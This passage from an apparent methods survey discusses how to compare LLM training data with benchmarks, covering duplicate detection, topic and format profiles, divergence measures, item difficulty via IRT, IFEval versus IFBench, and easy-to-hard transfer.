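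The filter in *FLUX* (2026), a report on pretraining data, flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, which overlapped with 517 evaluation items. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) gives its results as percentages of each benchmark, with separate columns for exact matches, n-grams and embeddings that show what each step added.

### Duplication or practice?

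All these counts depend on what qualifies as a duplicate, which for reworded material depends partly on what the benchmark should measure. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of their pairs by type. Near-verbatim copies and same-language paraphrases made up 25% of the CodeForces pairs and 22% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group, at 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, consisted of different problem statements that the same algorithm solves.

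One MBPP problem asks for the greatest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any substring of a binary string. A training item counted as its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each zero counts as +1 and each one as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second. Noticing this is arguably the hard part of the benchmark problem. A student who had learned the standard method for the second problem and recognised that it fits the first would get full credit and would not be accused of cheating.

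The final judge's instructions were also less strict than the study's own definition of a semantic duplicate. They only required the training problem to supply significant insight for a major part of the test problem. A stricter standard would put the CodeForces figure below 76%, but we can't tell how far below because the published breakdown counts pairs rather than problems.

Other teams set different limits on overlap. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* removes specific prompts that recur but deliberately keeps shared task types and templates, a rule that removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. The K2-Horizon developers generated 8.6 million documents of instruction-following practice, using 37 types of constraint modelled on those in IFEval. They took no prompts from evaluation sets, so, as with Olmo 3, only a comparison of tasks would show the overlap. The developers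 credit early instruction data for IFEval scores that models usually reach only after full post-training.

One could reply that training is meant to cover such items. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, citing François Chollet among others. They note that developers may no longer be aiming for models that generalise far beyond their data, and may prefer to bring all common tasks into the training distribution. K2-Horizon's developers describe their synthetic data in much the same way, as a means of widening what the model has seen and shifting it towards target domains. If users often ask for a function that flattens a list, a model that has practised this task serves them well, and its MBPP score fairly predicts how well it will handle such requests.

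Spiesberger and colleagues accept the point but say developers should then openly admit that they have given up the separation of training and test data, which the usual interpretation of a test score depends on. They add that even very good interpolation between familiar examples may not amount to handling unfamiliar ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because it is about what people claim on the basis of a score. Training on the benchmark's task types undermines the claim that a model can reason its way through new kinds of problem, but not the claim that it can write short Python functions, provided the benchmark's mix of tasks resembles what users want.

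## Comparing topics, tasks and wording

A training set may contain no duplicates of a benchmark's items and still consist largely of the same kinds of task. To measure this similarity, an analyst sorts both datasets into the same categories and compares their profiles, meaning the share of items in each category. The result depends heavily on the choice of categories and on whether the labeller, now usually a language model, applies them the same way to both datasets.

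### Choosing the categories

The simplest choice is a fixed taxonomy. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, has seven categories: practical guidance, seeking information, writing, technical help, self-expression, multimedia and other. A short list like this is easy to apply, but it loses detail, since "technical help" covers both a spreadsheet formula and an operating system fault. *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of information-seeking queries, still uses coarse categories of user intent because annotators can apply them more reliably.

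A taxonomy can also come from the data. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) had a language model write one to three free-form topics for every text in eleven climate datasets. A model then merged topics with the same meaning, starting from the most frequent, until no more would merge. This left between 1.6% and 6.7% of the original labels, from which the researchers built a list of 25 topics by hand. A model then assigned up to three of the 25 to each text. When a text has K ranked topics, their weights are in the ratio K : (K−1) : … : 1, so three topics count for 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Each text's weights add up to one, so texts with many topics don't count more than others.

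Open tagging uses no predefined list of tags. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, introduced it for SFT data by asking ChatGPT to tag each query with the intentions it found and explain each tag. They give the raw number of tags as over 12,000 in one place and over 100,000 in another. Many were variants of each other, such as "information retrieval" and "information_retrieval". Dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times left 8,541. Ignoring case, punctuation and word endings reduced these to 7,157, and merging tags with similar embeddings left 6,587. They also merged tags that almost always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". The frequency filter keeps the list manageable, but it can hide a shift. If a benchmark has fifteen questions on a subject absent from the training data, the filter deletes the tag that would show the difference.

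Lu and colleagues compared datasets by tag recall, the share of one dataset's distinct tags that also appear in another. This is coverage applied to tags instead of items. Mathematics and code datasets had higher recall within their own fields, as expected, and four large general datasets covered more of the other datasets' tags than the rest did. But recall ignores frequency. A tag on one training item in a million counts as much as a tag on half of the items, so large datasets tend to score well just because they are large.

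Clustering doesn't need labels. The analyst embeds the items of both datasets, clusters all the vectors together and counts how many items from each dataset fall into each cluster. MAUVE, a measure of the distance between whole sets of text, also starts from such clusters. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) grouped prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, into 400 clusters and then organised these into broader topics. Some of the resulting groups consisted of highly repetitive prompts, so a cluster is not always a topic, and someone has to read a sample from each one before naming it.

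*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) takes its categories from a model's internal activity, which it splits into separate features with a sparse autoencoder. It then scores how well a benchmark covers each feature. In prompts from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a feature for step-by-step mathematical explanations was among the best covered, and one for rejecting inappropriate requests was among the worst.

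### Asking a model to describe the difference

A profile can only show shifts that its categories capture. Seegmiller and Preum therefore object to measures of known properties such as topic, since prompts may change in ways nobody foresaw. One response is to have a model look for the differences, as Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) did in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*.

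Their system has two parts. A proposer, based on GPT-3, reads five texts from each dataset and completes a sentence about how the second group differs from the first. Repeating this with different samples gives 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is longer in sentence length". A second model, the verifier, then takes a text x₀ from the first dataset and a text x₁ from the second and decides whether x₁ fits the description s better. It does this in both orders, to cancel any preference for one position:

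score(s) = average of ½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A description that fits both datasets equally well scores about 0.5, and one that separates every pair scores 1. The system estimates the score from 400 random pairs and returns the five best descriptions.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what distinguished the positive class. The best version of the system produced a matching or close description among its top five for 76% of the datasets, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 model without fine-tuning or a verifier. The system also corrected a misunderstanding about SUBJ, a dataset that several papers had used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective text. It described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, and the dataset's original paper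 confirms that the texts came from those sources.

The samples were limited to five texts because GPT-3 could only take short inputs, and current models can read far more. The analyst still needs the verifier, because a fluent description based on a handful of texts may not fit the rest. Once a description passes, the analyst can turn it into a category and count how many texts in each dataset fit it.

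### Checking the labeller

The usual check on a labelling model is to have people label a sample and measure agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two labellers:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two people agree on 80% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6.

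Published checks of tag quality are often weaker than they appear. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 4,000 cases, and it found the tags correct for 96.1% of queries and consistent in meaning for 86.6% of tags. People checked only 40 of these cases. Their majority vote found no errors, but the true error rate could still be about 7%. The reported kappa of 0.92 between that vote and GPT-4 on correctness is hard to interpret, because kappa is zero or undefined when one side always gives the same verdict. None of these checks counted missing tags, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may not have found every tag that applied.

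Liu and colleagues had six people label 150 texts. The model's topic labels overlapped with the human ones by 0.71 on average (shared labels divided by all distinct labels that either side used). Pairs of people reached a kappa of 0.59 on topics. These two numbers are on different scales, so we can't compare them to tell whether the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The check also used five broad topic categories, while the main analysis uses 25 topics. Labellers usually agree less on fine distinctions, so agreement on the 25 was probably lower.

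Measured shift also depends on whether the labeller makes the same errors on both datasets. Equal error rates make the profiles look more alike than they are. With two categories, a labeller that puts 10% of each into the other will shrink a true difference of 0.30 to 0.24. Unequal error rates can produce an apparent shift where none exists. Suppose 20% of the items in both datasets are mathematics. The labeller misses 5% of these in the benchmark, where each is a bare equation, and 30% in the training data, where users bury them in long requests. The measured shares are then 19% and 14%. To rule this out, people need to label enough items from each dataset to estimate the error rates separately. The 15 items that Liu and colleagues took from each of their eight main datasets are too few for that.

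### From shares to a distance

Let pᵢ be the share of training items in category i, and qᵢ the share of benchmark items. Three measures are common:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Total variation (TV) is the share of items, from 0 to 1, that would have to change category for the two profiles to match. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the log of the ratio of a category's share of the benchmark to its share of the training data, then averages this over benchmark items. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and swapping the two profiles changes it. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each profile with the average of the two, so it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

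Here is an example with five categories.

| Category | Training (p) | Benchmark (q) | Difference | q ln(q/p) | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.139 | 0.555 |
| Programming | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.081 | 0.122 |
| Summarising | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.208 | −0.104 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.139 | −0.069 |
| Translation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.277 | −0.069 |
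| Sum (before rounding) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.404 | 0.434 |

The absolute differences sum to 0.80, so total variation is 0.40. KL from benchmark to training, KL(Q‖P), is 0.404 nats, and the reverse is 0.434. JS divergence is 0.099 nats. Although the two KL values are close, translation contributes most to KL(Q‖P), because its share of the benchmark is four times its share of the training data. Drafting contributes most to the reverse, because it is common in the training data but rare in the benchmark. KL(Q‖P) is therefore the better value to report when the concern is that the model lacks practice for the benchmark.

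KL(Q‖P) is infinite when a category that appears in the benchmark is empty in training. If the training data had no translation and 0.45 drafting, the last term would be 0.20 × ln(0.20/0). Total variation would rise only to 0.45 and JS to 0.156. The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every count before computing the shares, but KL then depends on that amount. With 1,000 training items, adding 1 to each category gives a KL of 1.17 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 2.10, and neither is more correct. Reporting total variation or JS together with the share of benchmark items in empty categories, which here is 20%, is more informative.

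The level of detail in the categories affects the measured distance at least as much as the formula does. If the analyst merges drafting, summarising and translation into "language tasks", and programming and mathematics into "technical tasks", both datasets have shares of 0.60 and 0.40, and every measure of distance is zero. If the analyst instead splits summarising into news (0.14 in training, 0.05 in the benchmark) and contracts (0.01 and 0.25), total variation rises to 0.49 and KL(Q‖P) to 0.949. Splitting a category can never lower any of the three measures, so anyone who wants a larger distance can get one by using finer categories.

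Finer categories also raise the distance that chance alone produces. If a dataset is spread evenly over five categories, two random samples of 1,000 items from it have an expected total variation of about 0.04. With 400 categories, it is about 0.35. A total variation of 0.40 would therefore be a large shift with five categories but close to the random-split baseline with 400, so the figure can't be interpreted without the number of categories and the sample sizes.

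Liu and colleagues instead use the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares, which is 0.70 for the example. Cosine similarity works with empty categories, but one large shared category can hide differences in the others. If two datasets each have half their items in the same topic and spread the other half evenly over ten topics that the other dataset lacks, their cosine similarity is 0.91, although their total variation is 0.50.

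### Wording and format

Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat logs to study mainly how users ask rather than what they ask, and the same separation is useful when measuring shift. Topic labels leave out wording and embeddings mix it with topic, so the analyst can give each prompt a second set of labels for its form, such as whether it is multiple choice, what answer format it requires and whether it includes worked examples. The number of constraints belongs with complexity rather than form. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares text datasets on similar attributes, including formal language, neutral tone and technical references.

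With a topic t and a format f for every item, KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL(Q(t, f)‖P(t, f)) = KL(Q(t)‖P(t)) + Σₜ q(t) KL(Q(f|t)‖P(f|t))

The first term on the right is the topic shift. The second is the format shift within each topic, averaged over the benchmark's topics. Suppose that in every category of the five-category example, 10% of training items and 80% of benchmark items are multiple choice. The format term is then 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.363 nats, and the topic term is 0.404 nats. Format would account for more than three quarters of the total shift, and a comparison of topics alone would miss that part.

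Researchers can test whether wording affects scores by keeping the test items fixed and changing only the instruction. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, a submission to a 2024 conference, did this with five early instruction-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Graduate students in language processing wrote 319 new instructions for over 80 tasks from two large benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench. The researchers compared these with instructions the models had seen in training.

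Accuracy fell for all five models with the unseen wordings, by between 2.2 and 5.6 points. The drops average 3.8 points, although the figure given in the paper's text is over five. They varied widely by task. The average drop on MMLU was under one point, while two models based on Alpaca's instruction data lost 14 and 15.7 points on tasks that require choosing one of several categories. For four of the five models, scores on BIG-bench question answering also varied much more among unseen wordings than among seen ones.

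Another result suggests that familiarity itself affected performance. Across seven tasks, an 11-billion-parameter model did better on average with a familiar instruction for the *wrong* task with the same answer format than with a correct but unfamiliar instruction. The model may have used the familiar wording to infer the answer format and worked out the task from the item. The gap did not shrink in larger models, at least up to 11 billion parameters, and worked examples in the prompt helped a little but not reliably.

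These models are several generations old, so the 3.8-point figure can't be assumed to hold for current ones. More recent evidence shows that wording still matters in some form. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhou and colleagues that language models answered questions in African American English less accurately than equivalent questions in Standard American English. That study compared dialects rather than seen and unseen instructions, so it does not show whether the weakness in the older models has shrunk.

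### Benchmark topics against real use

The same methods can compare a benchmark with what people ask in practice. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *MixEval*. They trained a model to find user queries in web pages and collected about two million. They then embedded 1,000 queries from most of the benchmarks and chat datasets, and placed them and the web queries on a two-dimensional map. They divided the map into 16 regions and had GPT-4 summarise the topics in each.

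Most benchmarks covered the map unevenly. BoolQ and Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, were closer to the web queries, and so was MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. DROP, supposedly a general benchmark, was mostly about history, politics, sport and demographics. The researchers then built a new benchmark by matching each web query to the most similar item in a pool of existing benchmarks. This corrects the mix of topics only as far as the pool allows, since a query with no good match still gets its nearest item. Web queries may also differ from what people would ask a chatbot.

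Liu and colleagues give firmer numbers, though only for climate questions. They compared about 6,000 real queries, from WildChat, another general chat log and a French climate assistant, with about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark, so the total variation distance between the two topic distributions is at least about 0.63. Users asked far more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered. Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, about 40 points more than its share of user queries. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing.

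Differences in intent and answer format remained when the researchers looked only at questions on atmospheric science, so topic does not explain them. The benchmark's format labels came from its own records, while the labels for user queries were a model's guesses at what kind of answer the user expected. This difference in labelling may account for some of the format gap, which reached 37 points for one format. All three sources of user queries had similar topic profiles, with cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.98, which makes it less likely that one unusual group of users produced the topic result.

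The mix of prompts from real users depends on where they were collected, though. About 30% of the LMArena prompts in *Who Defines "Best"?* are about programming, and over 1,000 are only greetings. Ni and colleagues likewise found more technical queries in LMArena data than in web queries or in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. A benchmark that matched LMArena perfectly would still be a poor match for users who mostly want help writing letters.

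Some studies compare benchmarks with work tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) took the 100 most common tasks in a dataset of Claude use, covering just over half of all prompts, and assigned them by hand to six capabilities, such as summarising and reviewing work. They found suitable benchmarks for only four of the six. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while employment and pay do not. Wang and colleagues' comparison is with what people do at work rather than what they ask of a model.

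The coverage figure in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) depends on the choice of denominator and on how broadly activities are categorized. The work activities behind its benchmarks account for 31.3% of the Claude conversations that can be matched to an activity, and 27.4% of all Claude use. The benchmarks include "Write computer programming code" but leave out "Modify software programs to improve performance", one of the most frequent activities in usage data. With slightly broader categories, they would cover both.

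## Comparing complexity and difficulty

Two datasets can match in topic and format while one is much more demanding than the other. Papers often use "complexity" and "difficulty" interchangeably to describe this difference. Complexity is a property of the item, such as the number of constraints in a prompt or steps in a solution. Difficulty is how often a given model or group of people fails the item, so it is defined only once that model or group is specified.

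The prompt "List three fruits as bullet points, in lower case, in under fifty words, and mention the word 'ripe'" has five constraints, but they are easy to meet together. One IFBench item type has only one constraint, to use only words with a prime number of letters, but it is hard to follow for even a short paragraph.

Questions that are easy for people can also be hard for models, and vice versa. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of benchmark items from the answers of over 4,000 language models per benchmark. A third-grade science question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving fell in the hardest tenth of its benchmark, and two models with 70 billion or more parameters got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a method of depositing thin films fell in the easiest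 tenth of another benchmark.

### Counting what an item asks for

Length is the easiest measure of complexity to compute, but it is unreliable because a long prompt may contain a pasted article and only ask for its title. Kordi and colleagues compared several complexity measures with their difficulty estimates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the items in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 in MATH but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, so longer answers tended to go with harder items in MATH and easier items in MMLU-Pro.

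The number of reasoning steps seems closer to what makes a problem demanding, but it did little better, with a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. The MATH figure comes only from problems at the benchmark's top level, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations. Step counts also depend on which solution was written down, since a clever solution can take two steps where a routine one takes nine. Synthetic tasks avoid this problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gets an exact value by counting the nodes and edges in the graph behind each problem, but ordinary user prompts have no such graph.

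Analysts can measure the complexity of instruction-following prompts by counting constraints, but this gives "answer in lower case" the same weight as "use only words of prime length" and ignores conflicts between constraints. Lu and colleagues instead count their topic and intention tags, reasoning that a prompt with more tags calls for more skills. Errors by the tagger make this count wrong, and merging two tags into one lowers the measured complexity of every item that had both.

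These measures are not interchangeable. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of hardness, including length, reasoning steps and school grade, and found fairly low correlations between them. The measure therefore needs to be specified in any claim that a benchmark is "more complex" than the training data, because a different measure may reverse the result.

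### Asking people or models for a rating

A rating reflects all aspects of an item at once, which makes it hard to interpret. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) has GPT-4o rate instructions from 1 to 10 for complexity, ambiguity and depth of reasoning together, so a vague request and a demanding one can receive the same score.

Model ratings are also poor estimates of difficulty for people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had about twenty language models rate the difficulty of over 4,000 exam questions, with the correct answers provided. The average rank correlation with difficulty measured on real test-takers was 0.28, and only 0.13 for medical licensing questions. GPT-5 reached 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. When each model also rated the questions as a weak, average and strong student, and the results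 were averaged, the mean correlation rose only to 0.35.

The models' ratings don't describe difficulty for models well either, since the models were close to chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong. Human ratings have a clearer meaning, but they describe difficulty for people, and Kordi and colleagues found that school grades and expert ratings were mostly weak guides to which items models fail.

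### The instruction-following difficulty score

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed a score that needs no rater. It compares how well a model predicts the answer y with and without the prompt x:

IFD(x, y) = L(y|x) / L(y)

L is the model's average loss per token on the answer, which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. The numerator is the loss with the prompt, and the denominator is the loss without it. If the loss is 1.2 with the prompt and 2.0 without it, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the prompt hardly helped the model predict the answer, which Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret as a hard instruction. A score above 1 means the prompt made prediction worse, and they discard the item because its answer probably doesn't belong to its prompt.

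In Alpaca, an early instruction dataset, requests to write a story were the most common type in the top 5% of scores, and requests to rewrite a sentence were the most common in the bottom 5%. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the creativity and understanding that stories require. A simpler explanation is that thousands of different stories could answer the same prompt, so knowing the prompt barely helps to predict any one of them, whereas a request to rewrite a sentence contains most of the words in its answer. The score therefore partly measures how much a prompt determines its answer, which is different from how often a model fails.

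The same ambiguity affects later work. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* treats a high score as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting instructions to improve them raised the mean score from 0.6423 to 0.6823, and concludes that the better results did not come from easier tasks. Under the first paper's interpretation, the rise would mean that the rewritten instructions had become more ambiguous or less helpful.

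The score does work for choosing training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest scores and compared it with a model trained on all of Alpaca. Human judges preferred the first model's answers in 49 of 100 cases and the second's in 26. This supports using the score as a filter, but it doesn't show that the score measures difficulty.

The score depends on the model that computes it, so comparing two datasets requires using the same model for both. The score also requires a written answer, which IFEval lacks because a program checks the constraints. A change in who wrote the answers will move the score even if the prompts stay the same. Finally, the formula varies between papers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divides perplexities instead of losses, which turns the 0.6 in the example into exp(1.2 − 2.0) = 0.45. An item with losses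 of 0.3 and 0.5 also scores 0.6 by the original formula but 0.82 by the newer one, so the two versions can rank items differently.

### Item response theory

Exam boards estimate difficulty from answers, using item response theory (IRT). Its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each respondent j an ability θⱼ and each item i a difficulty βᵢ:

P(j answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

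When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The analyst starts from a table of right and wrong answers and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. With two models and three items, the fitted values might give these chances:

| | Item with β = −1 | Item with β = 1 | Item with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Model with θ = 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

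If every model has answered every item, the one-parameter form ranks the items exactly as a count of failures would. It improves on the count when different models have answered different items, because it adjusts for items that were answered mostly by weak models. More elaborate versions add parameters for guessing or for how sharply an item separates strong from weak respondents. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which estimates difficulty from people's results for some datasets and from language models' answers for others, includes a parameter for guessing. Kordi and colleagues tried the elaborate versions but returned to the one-parameter form, because the four-parameter version placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

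Their difficulty rankings were stable. Refitting with a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order of items, and newer Qwen3 models, which weren't used in the estimates, also did worse on the items rated harder. But the method can't distinguish hard items from faulty ones, since models fail both. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, they found five wrong reference answers, just under 4% of that group.

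The main risk in measuring shift is comparing difficulties that are on different scales. Only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − β, enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Kordi and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so an item in the hardest tenth of GSM8K may well be easier than one in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro. To put training items and benchmark items on one scale, the same group of models has to answer samples of both, and the analyst has to fit all the answers together. Those models must not have trained on either sample, or the items they memorised will look easy. Few instruction datasets come with answers from even a handful of suitable models, so this takes far more work than counting words.

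### Comparing whole profiles

Once every item has a value on a common scale, the temptation is to compare the two averages. Here is an example with five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Training items | Benchmark items | Training, this level or harder | Benchmark, this level or harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 5% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 95% | 75% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
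| 4 | 25% | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 (hardest) | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |

Both sets have a mean difficulty of exactly 3, but the benchmark has five times the share of items at the hardest level. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items at levels 1 to 4 and 30% at level 5. It would score 87% on items distributed like the training data and 75% on the benchmark.

For a continuous measure such as β, a useful figure is the share of benchmark items above the training data's 95th percentile, which is about 5% when there is no shift. This figure is noisy because the tail contains few items. In a benchmark of 300 prompts, 5% is 15 items, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. It helps to report the number of hard training items as well as their share, because 5% of the 2.1 million SFT examples for the non-reasoning Olmo 3 would still be more than 100,000 items.

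The measure has to preserve the tail of hard items. In Li, Chen and colleagues' study, the model ratings clustered in a narrow band towards the easy end, although the true difficulties covered a broad range. A profile built from such ratings would show few hard items in either dataset and could hide the shift entirely.

### IFEval and IFBench

Instruction-following benchmarks show that a shift in complexity can involve the types of constraint as well as their number. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers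 had trained their models on these 25 types, so they built IFBench from 58 others. Its 300 prompts combine unreleased WildChat requests with constraints such as writing two statements for every question, making every Nth word French, or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

IFBench has more than twice as many types of constraint as IFEval, and the types are new. But its prompts contain at most two constraints each, compared with up to three in IFEval. Judged by the number of constraints per prompt, IFBench would therefore seem no harder than IFEval, and perhaps easier.

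Scores support the opposite conclusion. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025, both scored under 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained several smaller models by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded them for each constraint they met. The training prompts used IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones.

| Score in % | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
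|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (after preference tuning) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The gains on IFBench are at least as large as those on IFEval, so training on some constraints clearly helped with others. However, some of the IFBench constraints are similar to the training constraints. Both sets include placing a keyword as the mth word of the nth sentence, and both include writing palindromes, one in training and ten in IFBench. Comparing constraint types would have revealed these overlaps, which may account for a small part of the gain.

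Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training constraints, keeping the 29 new types and adding between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. IFEval results were best with all 25, but the number added made less difference to IFBench. They conclude that a larger and more varied set of types helps generalization. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither benchmark uses more than three per prompt.

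Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed only the numbers in them. For example, when the constraint limited the number of sentences, the training prompts allowed between 20 and 40 and the test prompts between 1 and 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test range did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range itself. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well or better. A familiar constraint can therefore lie outside the training distribution because of its value.

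*VerIF* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its training data covered only five broad types of constraint, but scores improved on most of IFEval's types, including some that the training data lacked. The gains were larger on the types it did cover.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to overfitting to IFEval. This is plausible but not established, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. A model that had never seen either benchmark's constraints might also fail more often at using prime-length words than at keeping to a word limit. Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty requires a control model trained the same way on IFBench's own constraint types. The training also lowered the Tülu model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 21.3%, and some answers satisfied the constraints while neglecting the request.

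### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

If models carried what they learned from easy items over to hard ones, a gap in difficulty between training data and benchmark would matter little. Two studies from 2024 found that they largely do. Hase and colleagues measured transfer with the share of the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The gap is the difference in score on hard test items between a model trained on hard items (the matched-training control) and one given no examples. If those models score 60% and 50%, and a model trained on easy items scores 58%, easy training recovers 80% of the gap. With Llama 2 70B and up to ten worked examples in the prompt, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on science questions, arithmetic and trivia, for every human measure of hardness used. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar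 results except on arithmetic, where transfer looked weaker. The share recovered also fell when the training items were much easier than the test items. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained language models on either levels 1 to 3 of MATH or all five levels. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% after training on the easier levels and 31.4% after training on all five, while the 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% and 35.4%. These scores cover test problems of every level, so they may understate the loss on hard problems. Levels 4 and 5 make up a little over half of MATH, so if the larger model's 3.2-point gap came entirely from those levels, the gap on them would be nearly 6 points. The full training set was also larger, which could explain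 some of the gap.

Sun and colleagues found better transfer in reward models, where one trained only on easy problems could still pick out good solutions to hard ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, training on small problems also improved results on larger ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning.

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by IRT difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the difficulty gap widened. When the gap was large, scores often fell below those of the untuned model. Training on hard items didn't reliably help with easy ones, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it lowered scores on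 the easy items. There was almost no gain anywhere on ARC, while GSM8K showed moderate transfer for the Qwen models but not for most Llama runs.

Kordi and colleagues think the definition of difficulty explains much of the disagreement. If human labels are only loosely related to what is hard for models, the "easy" and "hard" training sets will contain similar mixtures of items that are easy and hard for models. Suppose 55% of the items people call hard are hard for models, as are 45% of those they call easy. A model trained on the "easy" set still sees many items that are hard for models, so it should do well on the "hard" set even if nothing carries over from truly easy items to truly hard ones. Sorting items by IRT removes this overlap and shows the limit of what carries over from easy items to hard ones.

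This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with a measure based on the losses of smaller models. Their models also did worse on harder items by every human measure, so those labels captured some of what makes items difficult for models.

The two studies also measure success differently. Suppose an untuned model scores 60% on hard items and rises to 62% after training on either hard or easy items. Easy training recovers 100% of the gap by Hase and colleagues' formula, but transfer is only two points by Kordi and colleagues' measure, which is the gain over the untuned model. Kordi and colleagues' near-zero gains on ARC could mean that difficulty blocks transfer, or that these models had little left to learn from ARC questions of any difficulty. They can't distinguish the two because they trained on every item in a group, leaving no unseen items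 of the same difficulty for a matched-training control.

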